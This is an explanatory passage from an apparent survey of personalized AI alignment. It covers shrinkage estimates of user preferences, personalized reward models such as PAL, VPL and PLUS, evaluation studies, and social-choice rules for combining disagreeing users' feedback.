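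Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each person's result towards the average. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) traces the method to papers from the 1950s to the 1980s. Liu and colleagues connect disagreement among raters to hierarchical models, which use shrinkage to estimate individuals and the population together.

### How much a person's own answers should count

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of an assistant's answers a particular user would approve of in the long run. One guess is m, the average approval rate of all users. Another is x, the user's own approval rate over the n answers they have rated so far. The developer can combine them:

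estimate = w × x + (1 − w) × m

Here w is the weight on the user's own data. The best weight depends on how wrong each guess tends to be. Let τ be the standard deviation of users' true approval rates. Guessing m for everyone then gives an average squared error of τ², the variance between people. Let σ² be the variance of a single answer around the user's own true rate. The average of n independent answers then has an average squared error of σ²/n. The errors in x and m are unrelated, so the combined estimate has

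average squared error = w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

This is lowest when w × σ²/n = (1 − w) × τ², and solving for w gives

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

For example, suppose users approve of 60% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between users, so τ² is 0.01. A single yes-or-no rating from someone who approves about 60% of the time has a variance of about 0.25. If a new user approves of their first five answers, σ²/n is 0.05 and w is 0.01 / 0.06, or one-sixth. The estimate moves one-sixth of the way from 60% to 100%, to about 67%. The user's own ratings get as much weight as the population average only after 25 ratings.

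Five answers are weak evidence of a user's values. Across users, an estimate based only on those answers is typically wrong by about 22 points, compared with 10 points for the population average and about 9 for an estimate that combines the two.

If users differed more, the developer should rely on each user's own answers sooner. Suppose the standard deviation between users were 30 points. Each user's answers would also be more predictable, with an average variance of about 0.15, so w after five answers would be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.03), or 75%. If all five were approvals, the estimate would rise to 90%.

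Group averages can also serve as starting estimates. Suppose half of the users are coders, who approve 65% of the time on average, and the rest approve 55% of the time. The developer can start a new coder's estimate at 65%, and five approvals from that coder would raise it to about 70%. This is a reasonable use of a demographic label or job title because the person's own answers can still outweigh it.

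A developer can estimate τ² by measuring how much averages vary between users and subtracting the variation expected from chance. This requires knowing which answers came from the same person. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, so five thumbs-ups in one good conversation should count for less than five on different days.

Raj tested shrinkage on the 0-to-100 scores that 1,394 PRISM participants gave chatbot responses. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences scored each response, and a straight line converted the model's score into a prediction of the participant's score. With the same line for everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line to each person's scores reduced it to 23.7, and shrinking those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3. The shrunken lines were more accurate than the separate ones for 77% of people.

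Most of the benefit came from learning whether someone tends to give high or low scores. Knowing this doesn't help an assistant choose between two responses, because a person who scores everything 10 points higher still prefers the same one. The predictions were right about which response people preferred 68.3% of the time both before and after the correction.

### Many preferences at once

To choose better responses for someone, a developer needs to estimate the weight that person gives to each of many features, such as detail and friendliness. The developer can shrink each estimate towards the population average, and can also use correlations between preferences. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example that people who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too. Their method learns such correlations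 from people whose preferences are fully known, then chooses informative questions for a new user and predicts the user's other preferences from the answers.

According to Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) in *Agentic-Priors*, data about earlier users is a valid starting point only if the new user comes from the same population and is doing a comparable task. An average over programmers at work might be a poor starting estimate for a teenager who wants advice about a friend.

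When there are no earlier users, Arcanjo and colleagues ask a language model for the starting estimate. The model might estimate how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour, and the method then updates that figure based on the traveller's choices. They tested this on seven datasets of choices, including choices of transport, cars, beer and credit cards. Before a user had made any choices, the language model's estimates improved accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points over starting with no information.

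By one measure, the language model's estimate was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset. A company with a few dozen real users may therefore do better by learning from them than from the model. On most datasets, telling the model about the individual user added little, so it was mainly supplying knowledge about the task and about people in general.

The researchers also asked the language model for a plausible range for each quantity. Its ranges were too narrow and would have needed widening about 16-fold. Using them as given would be like setting τ far too small in the shrinkage formula, so a user's own choices would hardly count. The researchers used a fixed, wider range instead.

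### Prototypes and user vectors

Personalized reward models usually learn the relevant features from data instead of starting with predefined ones such as detail and friendliness. They represent each user as a short list of numbers, called a user vector, and most of the model is trained on everyone's feedback.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds each user's vector from a small number of prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences. EM-DPO also assumes a few types of user, but PAL allows a person to be a mixture of them. Suppose one prototype's ideal summary is 50 words long and another's is 200. A user weighted 40% on the first and 60% on the second would have an ideal length of 140 words. Real prototypes are points in a space with many dimensions, where similar responses lie close together. In one version of PAL, a response scores higher the closer it is to the user's ideal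 point.

PAL trains on comparisons labelled with the rater's ID. Training adjusts the prototypes, the space and each rater's weights together until the model predicts the recorded choices well. For a new user, the developer keeps the shared parts fixed and estimates only the weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to 100%. Before the user has answered anything, the developer can start with the average of existing users' weights. Chen and colleagues proved that, given enough other users, the number of answers needed from each person depends on the number of prototypes rather than the much larger number of features.

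Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts. With 10 answers from each new user, it predicted that user's other choices correctly 92% of the time, compared with about 55% for an earlier personalized method. However, the preferences in this test were artificial. The majority always preferred the longer summary and the minority the shorter one, so PAL had to learn only which of two groups each person belonged to. On a dataset of real choices between images, PAL beat the best earlier model by about 2 points, but it could do so even with a single prototype for everyone, so the improvement is not evidence that personalization helped. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's choices in such datasets look alike partly because they were following strict rubrics.

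*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes *variational preference learning* (VPL), an influential earlier method that trains two networks together. An encoder takes several of a user's comparisons and produces a range of plausible vectors for that user. A reward model then scores responses using a vector from this range. Training rewards both networks for predicting the user's choices, but penalizes the encoder for producing a range far from a standard one shared by all users. The encoder should therefore depart from the standard range only when the user's choices justify it, which is much the same idea as shrinkage.

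The encoder turns a new user's answers to a few questions into a vector, and neither network needs retraining. The range also shows how uncertain the model is, so the developer can choose the questions that would reduce the uncertainty most. In simulated control tasks, this method achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

Poddar and colleagues created simulated users from the UltraFeedback dataset, some of whom cared only about helpfulness and others only about honesty. VPL predicted their choices about 75% of the time, while an ordinary reward model was right 50% of the time. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. These gains are probably larger than a developer should expect in practice, because the researchers removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, where an ordinary reward model does well.

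### Summaries in words

A user vector is hard for anyone to read, including the user. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLUS, a method that replaces the vector with a short written summary of what the person likes. A language model writes the summary from the person's past conversations, and a reward model then uses it to predict which of two new responses the person will choose.

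The two models take turns training. The reward model learns to make better predictions from the current summaries, and the summarizer learns to write summaries that lead to better predictions. Without this training, the summarizer often picks out the wrong things. In a test where simulated users preferred to talk about either cats or dogs, the untrained summarizer described one user as preferring short, factual information. After training, it wrote that a user was interested in cats and not in dogs.

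For a new user, the summarizer needs only some past conversations, with or without ratings. The user can read the summary, and a developer could let them correct it. The developer can also give the summary to a different assistant without retraining that assistant.

On two kinds of simulated user like those in the VPL study, PLUS predicted users' choices correctly 69% of the time, while VPL and an ordinary reward model were both right 58% of the time. The VPL paper reported 75% for its method, so VPL's results seem to depend heavily on the setup. PLUS also did better on a kind of preference it hadn't been trained on. After training on users who liked cats or dogs, it correctly predicted the choices of users who liked birds or rabbits 94% of the time, compared with 45% for VPL, which is slightly worse than guessing.

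PRISM's real users were much harder to predict. Nam and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 people, then tested it on new conversations with the same people and on 308 people it had never seen:

| Method | Familiar people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Distributional preference learning | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Past conversations given in full | 60.1% | 60.6% |
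| PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |

PLUS did slightly better than the other methods for familiar people. For new people, both methods that ignore who the user is did better than all three that personalize. The researchers think the unpersonalized models succeeded by predicting the majority's choice, and that 1,000 people were too few for the other models to learn how such varied users differ.

GPT-4o also wrote personalized responses from PLUS summaries of new users, and these won 72% of comparisons against its usual responses. But another reward model, rather than the users, judged the comparisons, based on what people had said about their preferences in a survey. That model predicted new users' real choices only 62% of the time, so the win rate is weak evidence that the users themselves would have been happier with the personalized responses.

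In another test, GPT-4o had to predict which of two responses a new user had chosen. Adding the user's PLUS summary raised its accuracy from 66% to 72%. GPT-4.1 was right 74% of the time with or without the summary. Perhaps the summaries mostly gave GPT-4o general advice about good answers, such as being balanced and detailed, which GPT-4.1 didn't need. Swapping summaries between users would help to settle this, because general advice would work just as well after the swap.

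### Eight methods compared

Studies that introduce a method tend to test it on data that suits it. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight approaches on the same three datasets. In one, five real people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. The other two were synthetic, with six and eight simulated users.

The best method, which learned a vector for each user while also learning from everyone's choices, outperformed training a separate reward model for each user by at most 6%. This is roughly what the shrinkage formula would predict, because with thousands of comparisons per user, each user's own data should get nearly all the weight and other people's data could add little. An ordinary product would have far less data from each user and should benefit more from sharing data across users.

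The gains also depended on how much people disagreed. In one synthetic dataset, the users disagreed about every comparison by design, and personalization helped a lot. The five real people each agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of comparisons, which left little for a personalized model to improve.

Dong and colleagues also looked for side effects. They further trained a reward model that was already good at recognizing safe and well-reasoned answers, using the choices of individual users. Models trained on the synthetic datasets became better at predicting those users' choices but lost up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. Test results hardly changed when the training data came from the five real people.

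The losses are a reason for caution, but they concern reward models, not finished assistants. Further training on narrow data may also have caused some of the loss, and it could do so whether the data held one person's choices or a thousand people's. A developer might avoid much of the loss by keeping the general reward model for safety and using the personalized one only to choose among acceptable answers.

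The researchers tested each method on new users, giving it between 30 and 300 comparisons from each person. Reusing the reward model of the most similar existing user worked only slightly better than using one model for everyone. Group preference optimization, which is trained to predict people's preferences from a few examples, was nearly as accurate as models trained on a user's full data. But the users were simulated and never contradicted themselves, and even 30 comparisons is more than the average PRISM participant supplied.

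Other methods also learn from very little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a shared reward model so that a small amount of feedback from a new user is enough to adjust it. In *From Personal to Collective* (2025), adding a memory of what users have in common improved results by up to 18% for the quarter of users with the shortest histories. It also helped some of the most active users, because a model that relied only on their own histories had become too narrow. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) tested a method that learns patterns from many users and then adds a small correction for each person. With a single record from each new user, it classified texts correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.3% for a method that trains a separate add-on for each user. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model can rely mostly on shared patterns when a user is new.

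### Better predictions without better answers

These methods are of little use unless predicting people's choices more accurately leads to better answers. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether it does. Retraining an assistant for each user takes too much computation, so they used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the assistant unchanged. At each step, the assistant considers several possible next words, and the user's reward model adjusts their scores.

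They first checked whether the combined scores favoured the responses that users preferred. On the Reddit summaries, this was only weakly related to the accuracy of the reward model alone. The rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the methods identically. The result was similar on PRISM, where VPL's reward model was almost 10 points less accurate than one trained for everyone but guided the assistant about equally well.

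They also confirmed that personalized reward models struggle with new PRISM users. On the full test set, the model trained for everyone was right 64.5% of the time, while the seven personalized models were right between 49% and 63% of the time.

To test the answers themselves, the researchers used abstracts of scientific papers and their original titles. Each method learned from some of an author's earlier title choices, then wrote titles for that author's other papers. The researchers scored each new title by how many words it shared with the original. A reward model trained for everyone was 85% accurate, and a personalized one called LoRE was 66% accurate. With the largest assistant, both led to scores of 46.0, barely above the 45.5 it scored without a reward model.

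Putting some of the author's past examples into the prompt worked better. When the examples came from papers on similar subjects, the score rose to 48.9. With assistants of 3 billion parameters or more, this approach beat all the reward models, but the smallest assistants could not make good use of the examples. Rezk and colleagues therefore recommend it over personalized reward models for all but small assistants.

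That is sensible practical advice, though a title is an odd test of someone's values. Examples from similar papers may help because they contain the author's technical vocabulary rather than because they reveal what the author likes. The study also tested only one way of using reward models, and training an assistant with them might give different results.

Dong and colleagues had found almost the opposite. When they put three of a user's past choices into the prompt, Llama 2, a model from 2023, did little better than guessing. They blame its limited ability to learn from examples. Newer assistants are much better at this, which probably explains part of the difference. The tasks also differed, since Dong and colleagues asked the model to predict a choice rather than write anything.

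The study by Rezk and colleagues also shows why researchers should not use a reward model to evaluate the titles it guided. They used each model to compare those titles with the assistant's ordinary ones. The model trained for everyone rated its guided titles higher 99.9% of the time, although they were hardly any better than the ordinary ones when compared with the real titles.

### One question from each of 2,830 people

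Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested reward models on questions from 2,830 people about the arts, lifestyle and society. The dataset lists what each person wanted the answer to cover. For every question, a language model wrote one response that met these wishes and deliberately wrote another that ignored them. The reward models then had to pick the response that suited the person.

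The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Reward models designed for personalization did worse, at 49% to 68%, with PAL no better than guessing. But the benchmark has only one question per person, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from several of a user's choices. The results therefore don't show how well those methods would work for a returning user.

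The main results also don't measure knowledge of the individual, because most of the models received no information about the person. They could still beat chance because many of the wishes were things most people would want. Human raters gave the rejected responses somewhat lower marks for general quality, about 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 versus 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones, so a model could often find the right response by picking the one with higher general quality.

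When Ma and colleagues added people's earlier questions, the reward models' accuracy fell. The models had not learned to use these questions, which don't directly show what a person wants from a new answer. Training another model to turn the history into a list of likely wishes made up for the loss and often raised accuracy above its original level. This supports the approach in PLUS, where a model has to work out which parts of a person's history are relevant before they are used to judge an answer.

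### People unlike anyone in the training data

Shrinkage gives the lowest average error over the population, but not the lowest error for each person. In the earlier example, where approval averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, consider a user who approves of 90% of answers. After this user has rated five answers, the shrinkage estimate will be about 65% on average and will typically be wrong by 25 points. An estimate from those five ratings alone would typically be wrong by only 13 points.

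For a user whose true rate is 60%, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 22 points to less than 4. Many more people are near the average than three standard deviations above it, so the total error goes down even though the estimates for unusual users get worse.

This kind of error shrinks as the person gives more feedback. The average estimate for the unusual user rises to 75% after 25 answers and 84% after 100. But a model built from prototypes may stay wrong however much feedback the person gives. If the prototypes are preferences for summaries of 50 and 200 words, no mixture of them can represent someone who wants 400, and the model would still settle on 200 after a thousand answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding new prototypes as new kinds of people arrive.

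VPL had a similar problem with people who liked birds or rabbits, since its encoder had learned only to tell cat lovers from dog lovers. Written summaries are more flexible because they can describe a preference that no earlier user had. But the reward model still has to use the description correctly, and PLUS did worse than an ordinary reward model for new people in PRISM.

A reward model can also serve someone badly even when their feedback is in the training data. One of the eight simulated users in the study by Dong and colleagues agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A single reward model for all users failed this user, but a separate model trained on the user's own choices worked well. The method with the best average results, which shared information between users, was only partly successful for this user.

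A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have chosen that method and missed the problem. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for each user, especially for those who often disagree with the majority. A developer can also compare its predictions with each user's latest choices. When the predictions are repeatedly wrong for someone, the developer should give more weight to that person's own answers or ask them what they want.

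## Choosing what a system should do for people who disagree

A developer that knows exactly what each of its users wants still has to decide what to do when they want different things. Suppose an assistant can answer some request with response X or response Y. For 70% of users, X is worth 1 point and Y is worth nothing, and for the other 30% it is the other way round. No compromise response exists, but the assistant can give X in some conversations and Y in others. If it gives X with probability p, then

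average utility = 0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p)

| Rule | How often it gives X | Majority gets | Minority gets | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize average utility | Always | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Maximize the worst-off group's expected utility (max-min) | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Proportional choice | 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Separate models | Only to users who want it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

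To maximize average utility, a developer has to know which response people prefer and how much they care, but pooled votes often don't reveal how much they care.

The max-min rule requires the developer to know the groups and to compare their utilities. It ignores the groups' sizes, so even a minority of 1% would get its response half the time. It also depends on how finely the developer divides people. If one user in a hundred wanted only a third response, Z, each of the three responses would appear a third of the time.

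To choose proportionally, a system needs to know only what share of people like each response best. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) offers one way to defend this approach, a condition it calls the procedural core, under which no group could represent its members better by controlling its proportional share of the decisions. Always giving X fails this condition, because the minority could use its 30% of the decisions to get Y. But proportional choice is fair to groups rather than to individuals, and someone who wants X still gets Y in three conversations out of ten.

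Separate models satisfy everyone, but the developer has to know which users want which response. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise in which the developer trains one model for each cluster of similar users. With fewer clusters, each model has more data to learn from but fits its users less well. Here two clusters would be enough.

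### Minimizing the largest regret

Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), following the economist Charles Manski, defines a policy's regret as how far it falls short of the best one available. Chidambaram and colleagues use this rule to merge their assistants so that no type of user loses too much by giving up its own assistant.

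In the example, the majority's regret is 1 − p and the minority's is p. The larger regret is smallest when p is one-half, which is also the max-min result. The two rules differ when one group can't gain as much as the other. Suppose Y is worth only 0.4 to the minority. Max-min then gives X 29% of the time, which leaves both groups with 0.29. Minimax regret gives X 71% of the time, because the majority has more to lose. Max-min therefore favours people who get little even from their best option, while minimax regret favours people for whom the choice makes a big difference.

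### Max-min in practice

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained assistants with the max-min rule. Their method sorts raters into groups, much as EM-DPO does, and trains a reward model for each. At every later step, it finds the group that the assistant serves worst and adjusts the assistant to please that group more. The method requires a record of which rater made each choice.

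They tested the method on two groups of users that GPT-4 simulated and measured how often the trained assistant's answers beat the original assistant's. An ordinary reward model trained on ten users from the first group for every one from the second produced an assistant that won 55% of the time by the first group's standards and 45% by the second's. The max-min assistant won 57.5% and 60% of the time, respectively.

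However, the max-min assistant seems to have learned from equal numbers of both groups. An ordinary reward model trained on equal numbers led to win rates of 56% and 52%, so in the fairer comparison the second group gains 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, that gain could be due to chance.

The first group lost nothing, perhaps because the two groups' wishes were compatible. In a smaller experiment, for instance, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. When people want incompatible things, as with X and Y, helping the minority always makes the majority worse off.

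### Why only weighted sums are well defined

Max-min has a deeper problem when the developer infers utilities from people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on differences in utility, so the developer can't tell from them whether one person values every option 10 points more than another person does.

Shirali and colleagues proved that this rules out most ways of combining utilities. They consider rules that score each response using only people's utilities for that response. If adding a separate constant to each person's utilities never changes how such a rule ranks responses, then under mild conditions the rule must be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

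Suppose the minority in the example really values Y at 11 and X at 10, which leaves its choices unchanged. Each response's average utility rises by 3, so X still leads by 0.4. But the majority is now worse off than the minority whatever the assistant does, so max-min gives X every time instead of half the time. Nash social welfare, which maximizes the product of everyone's utilities, has the same fault. It gives X 70% of the time with the original numbers and every time with the new ones.

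The theorem allows unequal weights, but Shirali and colleagues think weighting some people more than others would need a strong justification. Using equal weights still requires assuming that a point means the same for everyone, as in the college admissions example. The Bradley–Terry formula derives points from how consistently people choose, so a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much.

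The theorem would no longer apply if a developer collected information that fixes the constants. The developer might ask people to compare each response with getting no reply, and assume that everyone values getting no reply at zero. This would make max-min usable, although the assumption may be wrong for someone who badly needs help.

Another option is a rule that takes other responses into account. Shirali and colleagues point out that Borda count avoids the theorem this way. Minimax regret does too, because regret is the difference between a person's utility for their best option and for the one they get, and adding 10 points to both leaves it unchanged. But regret depends on which options are available. According to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), a limit on regret for one set of options generally does not apply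 to another. Low regret also doesn't mean that the developer has learned someone's utilities. If X is the only decent response today, giving it to everyone causes no regret but doesn't show what each person would want from a better selection.

### Proportional choice from pairwise votes

Proportional choice avoids the problem of unknown constants because it uses only people's favourites. The simplest version, known as random dictatorship, picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite response. But pairwise votes often can't reveal how many people have each favourite, so Kim and colleagues use the upper limit on each share. If u is a response's lowest win rate against any other response, their policy is

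chance of giving a response = its u / the sum of all the u's

For X and Y, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3, so the policy is exactly proportional. In the earlier example, where A beats both B and C, and B beats C, each by two to one, the limits for A, B and C are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The assistant therefore gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each.

Those votes could come from either a population split equally between the three favourites or one in which two-thirds favour A and nobody favours B. In both cases, every group gets its favourite at least three-quarters as often as would be proportional to its size. But in the second case, the assistant gives B a quarter of the time, even though it is nobody's favourite.

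Kim and colleagues proved that their policy meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Monotonicity: if people move a response up their rankings, its chance does not fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it.
- Population-proportional alignment: a response's chance is at least some fraction, α, of the share of people who like it best.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group's size limits how far it can raise its favourite's chance by misreporting its preferences. For this policy, a group with 30% of the population could never get above 65%.

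Standard RLHF and Nash learning fail the last two. When 51% of people prefer X, both methods would give X all the time. No method that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee an α above 2 divided by the number of responses, so none can guarantee strong proportionality. With 20 responses, this limit is 0.1.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. If one response beats every other by a majority, a strict majority rule always chooses it, so people with a different favourite never get theirs. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts the policy towards the response with the highest u. On people's rankings of 20 films, the most proportional setting achieved an α of 0.49, and its choices beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time. The most majoritarian setting raised that to 78%, but α fell to zero.

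They also trained a small language model on preferences about style that GPT-4.1 supplied. The proportional version had an α of 0.50, compared with 0.38 for direct preference optimization, and beat the original model almost as often. On preferences about expertise, α was much lower for both methods, at 0.14 for the proportional version and 0.13 for direct preference optimization.

### Ensembles that match the vote

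A developer can also keep several reward models instead of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of reward models and give each a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer X and 30% prefer Y, one model that scores X higher, weighted 70%, and one that scores Y higher, weighted 30%, would be enough. The developer can train an assistant on each model, then either pick an assistant at random according to the weights, show users several assistants' answers, or let each user choose an assistant.

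The researchers allow imperfect calibration and measure the error as ε, the average squared gap between the weights and the votes. They prove that the number of models needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many people there are. This bound follows from random sampling. Suppose we pick k people at random and build a reward model for each. If a share p of the population prefers the first response, the share in the sample has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 people must therefore match the votes to within about 10 percentage points on a typical pair.

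This proves that a good ensemble exists, but finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general, even with exact vote shares for a single prompt. In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the models one at a time, each on the errors the earlier ones left. The method needs votes from several people on each pair, but no record of who they were.

They tested it on four datasets, three with human raters and one with scores from other models. Ensembles of two to four models matched held-out votes better than the best possible single model, which always sides with the majority. That single model is easier to beat when majorities are small. In one dataset, the majority averaged 63%. On a pair split 63–37, the single model is off by 37 points, while two equally weighted models that always contradict each other are off by 13. The test was harder for summaries of Reddit posts,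 where majorities averaged 84%. On a pair split 84–16, the contradictory models would do worse than the single one.

Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble may not contain anyone's actual preferences. In the earlier population, half the people rank three responses B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Two equally weighted models that rank them A, B, C and C, B, A match the vote split on every pair, but neither ranks B first, although half the people do.

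The same thing can happen across prompts. If half of users want brief answers and half want a formal tone, an ensemble might have one model that is brief and formal and another that is long and casual, even if everyone who wants brevity also wants a casual tone. Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous votes can't be used to reconstruct each person's combination of preferences, and aim only to match the votes. So even the closest model may fit a user poorly.

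### Personalized models within shared limits

Separate models did best in the 70–30 example. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for using them widely, within safety limits that are the same for everyone. In this proposal, an assistant would freely adapt its tone, length, format and level of expertise to each user. On sensitive or value-laden topics, it could adapt only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what it has inferred about them. It would never adapt factual accuracy, safety-critical information or protections for third parties.

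Gârbacea describes personalization as helping people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is true of X and Y if the developer knows which one each person wants. It is less certain for new users, because personalized reward models often did worse than a shared one for people who were not in the training data.

It can also be hard to tell style from substance. In one of Gârbacea's examples, some users like an assistant to acknowledge uncertainty, while others prefer confident assertions. But an assistant that leaves "probably" out of a medical answer has changed what the answer claims. Gârbacea proposes settling the limits of personalization through open deliberation that people can contest. Bounded personalization therefore still requires collective decisions, but about fewer things.

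*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) pairs many of the benefits of personalisation with risks. A more useful assistant may encourage dependence, and one that seems more empathetic may lead people to form unhealthy attachments or reveal too much. An assistant that adapts to someone's views may reinforce their biases, which may make society more polarised if it happens to many people.

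Personalization also requires personal data. Developers can fill gaps in what they know about a user with data from similar people. This usually improves predictions, but Kirk and colleagues regard it as a form of profiling that the user may not have agreed to. They based their list of harms largely on studies of earlier language models, social media and recommender systems, so it is a guide to what to look for, not evidence of how common each harm is.

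They don't regard a shared model as neutral either. In one early project, about 20 workers supplied 80% of the feedback, so the assistant was in effect personalized to them. They propose three tiers, in which laws set limits that nobody can change, companies may add their own restrictions, and users adapt the assistant within what remains.

### When everyone should get the same answer

Shirali and colleagues say that one shared policy may be better when the developer does not know which type of user it is serving, or when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

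Dividing responses among competing views makes little sense for questions of fact. If 30% of users believed a false claim about a vaccine, an assistant using proportional choice would repeat the claim in three conversations out of ten. Separate models for each group would repeat it only to the people who already believed it. The developer needs evidence about vaccines, and better preference data would not help.

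*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes an experiment with nine language models that can test whether personalization weakens accuracy. A simulated user states a wrong belief about a question in law or philosophy, and the researchers compare how often each model agrees with the belief when it has a description of the user and when it doesn't.

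Effects on other people are another reason for a shared policy. Suppose X and Y are two ways of drafting a letter from a landlord to a tenant. Separate models might satisfy every landlord, but the tenants who receive the letters never rated them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, recommend starting with everyone a system affects, then collecting feedback from a representative sample of them. They also warn that AI systems with different goals may conflict, and note that some institutions, such as a national government, may need a single system for everyone.

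### Making the voting rule explicit

Where people do have to share a policy, Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule for combining feedback openly, using social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Standard training already applies a rule, but hardly anyone chose it. They show how much the choice can matter with 23 people who rank three responses:

| People | Ranking |
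|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes and counts again, picks A. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest of three majorities that form a cycle, picks B. All three are respectable voting rules, so which response counts as "what people want" depends on the rule the developer uses.

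Conitzer and colleagues suggest two ways to build an explicit rule into training. In the first, a jury of several people ranks the same responses, and the developer combines their rankings before training the reward model. This requires more than one judgement per prompt, but no information about the jurors.

In the second approach, the developer records raters' characteristics and trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate any response. The developer then uses the model to predict ratings for a representative sample of the population and combines the predictions. This can correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters, but only if the characteristics predict preferences well, and age, gender and race often don't.

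Once raters know how their ratings are combined, some may try to exploit the method. Suppose three people rate a response from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first rater can lower the average to 4 by giving a 0. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 either way, so exaggerating achieves nothing. But the median would also stay at 6 if the 0 were honest and the response were dangerous for that person. Park and colleagues propose having raters divide 100% among several responses and pay a cost calculated so that honesty is their best strategy. The percentages could record more than a simple vote, but the method would be hard to use with people who press a thumbs button for free.
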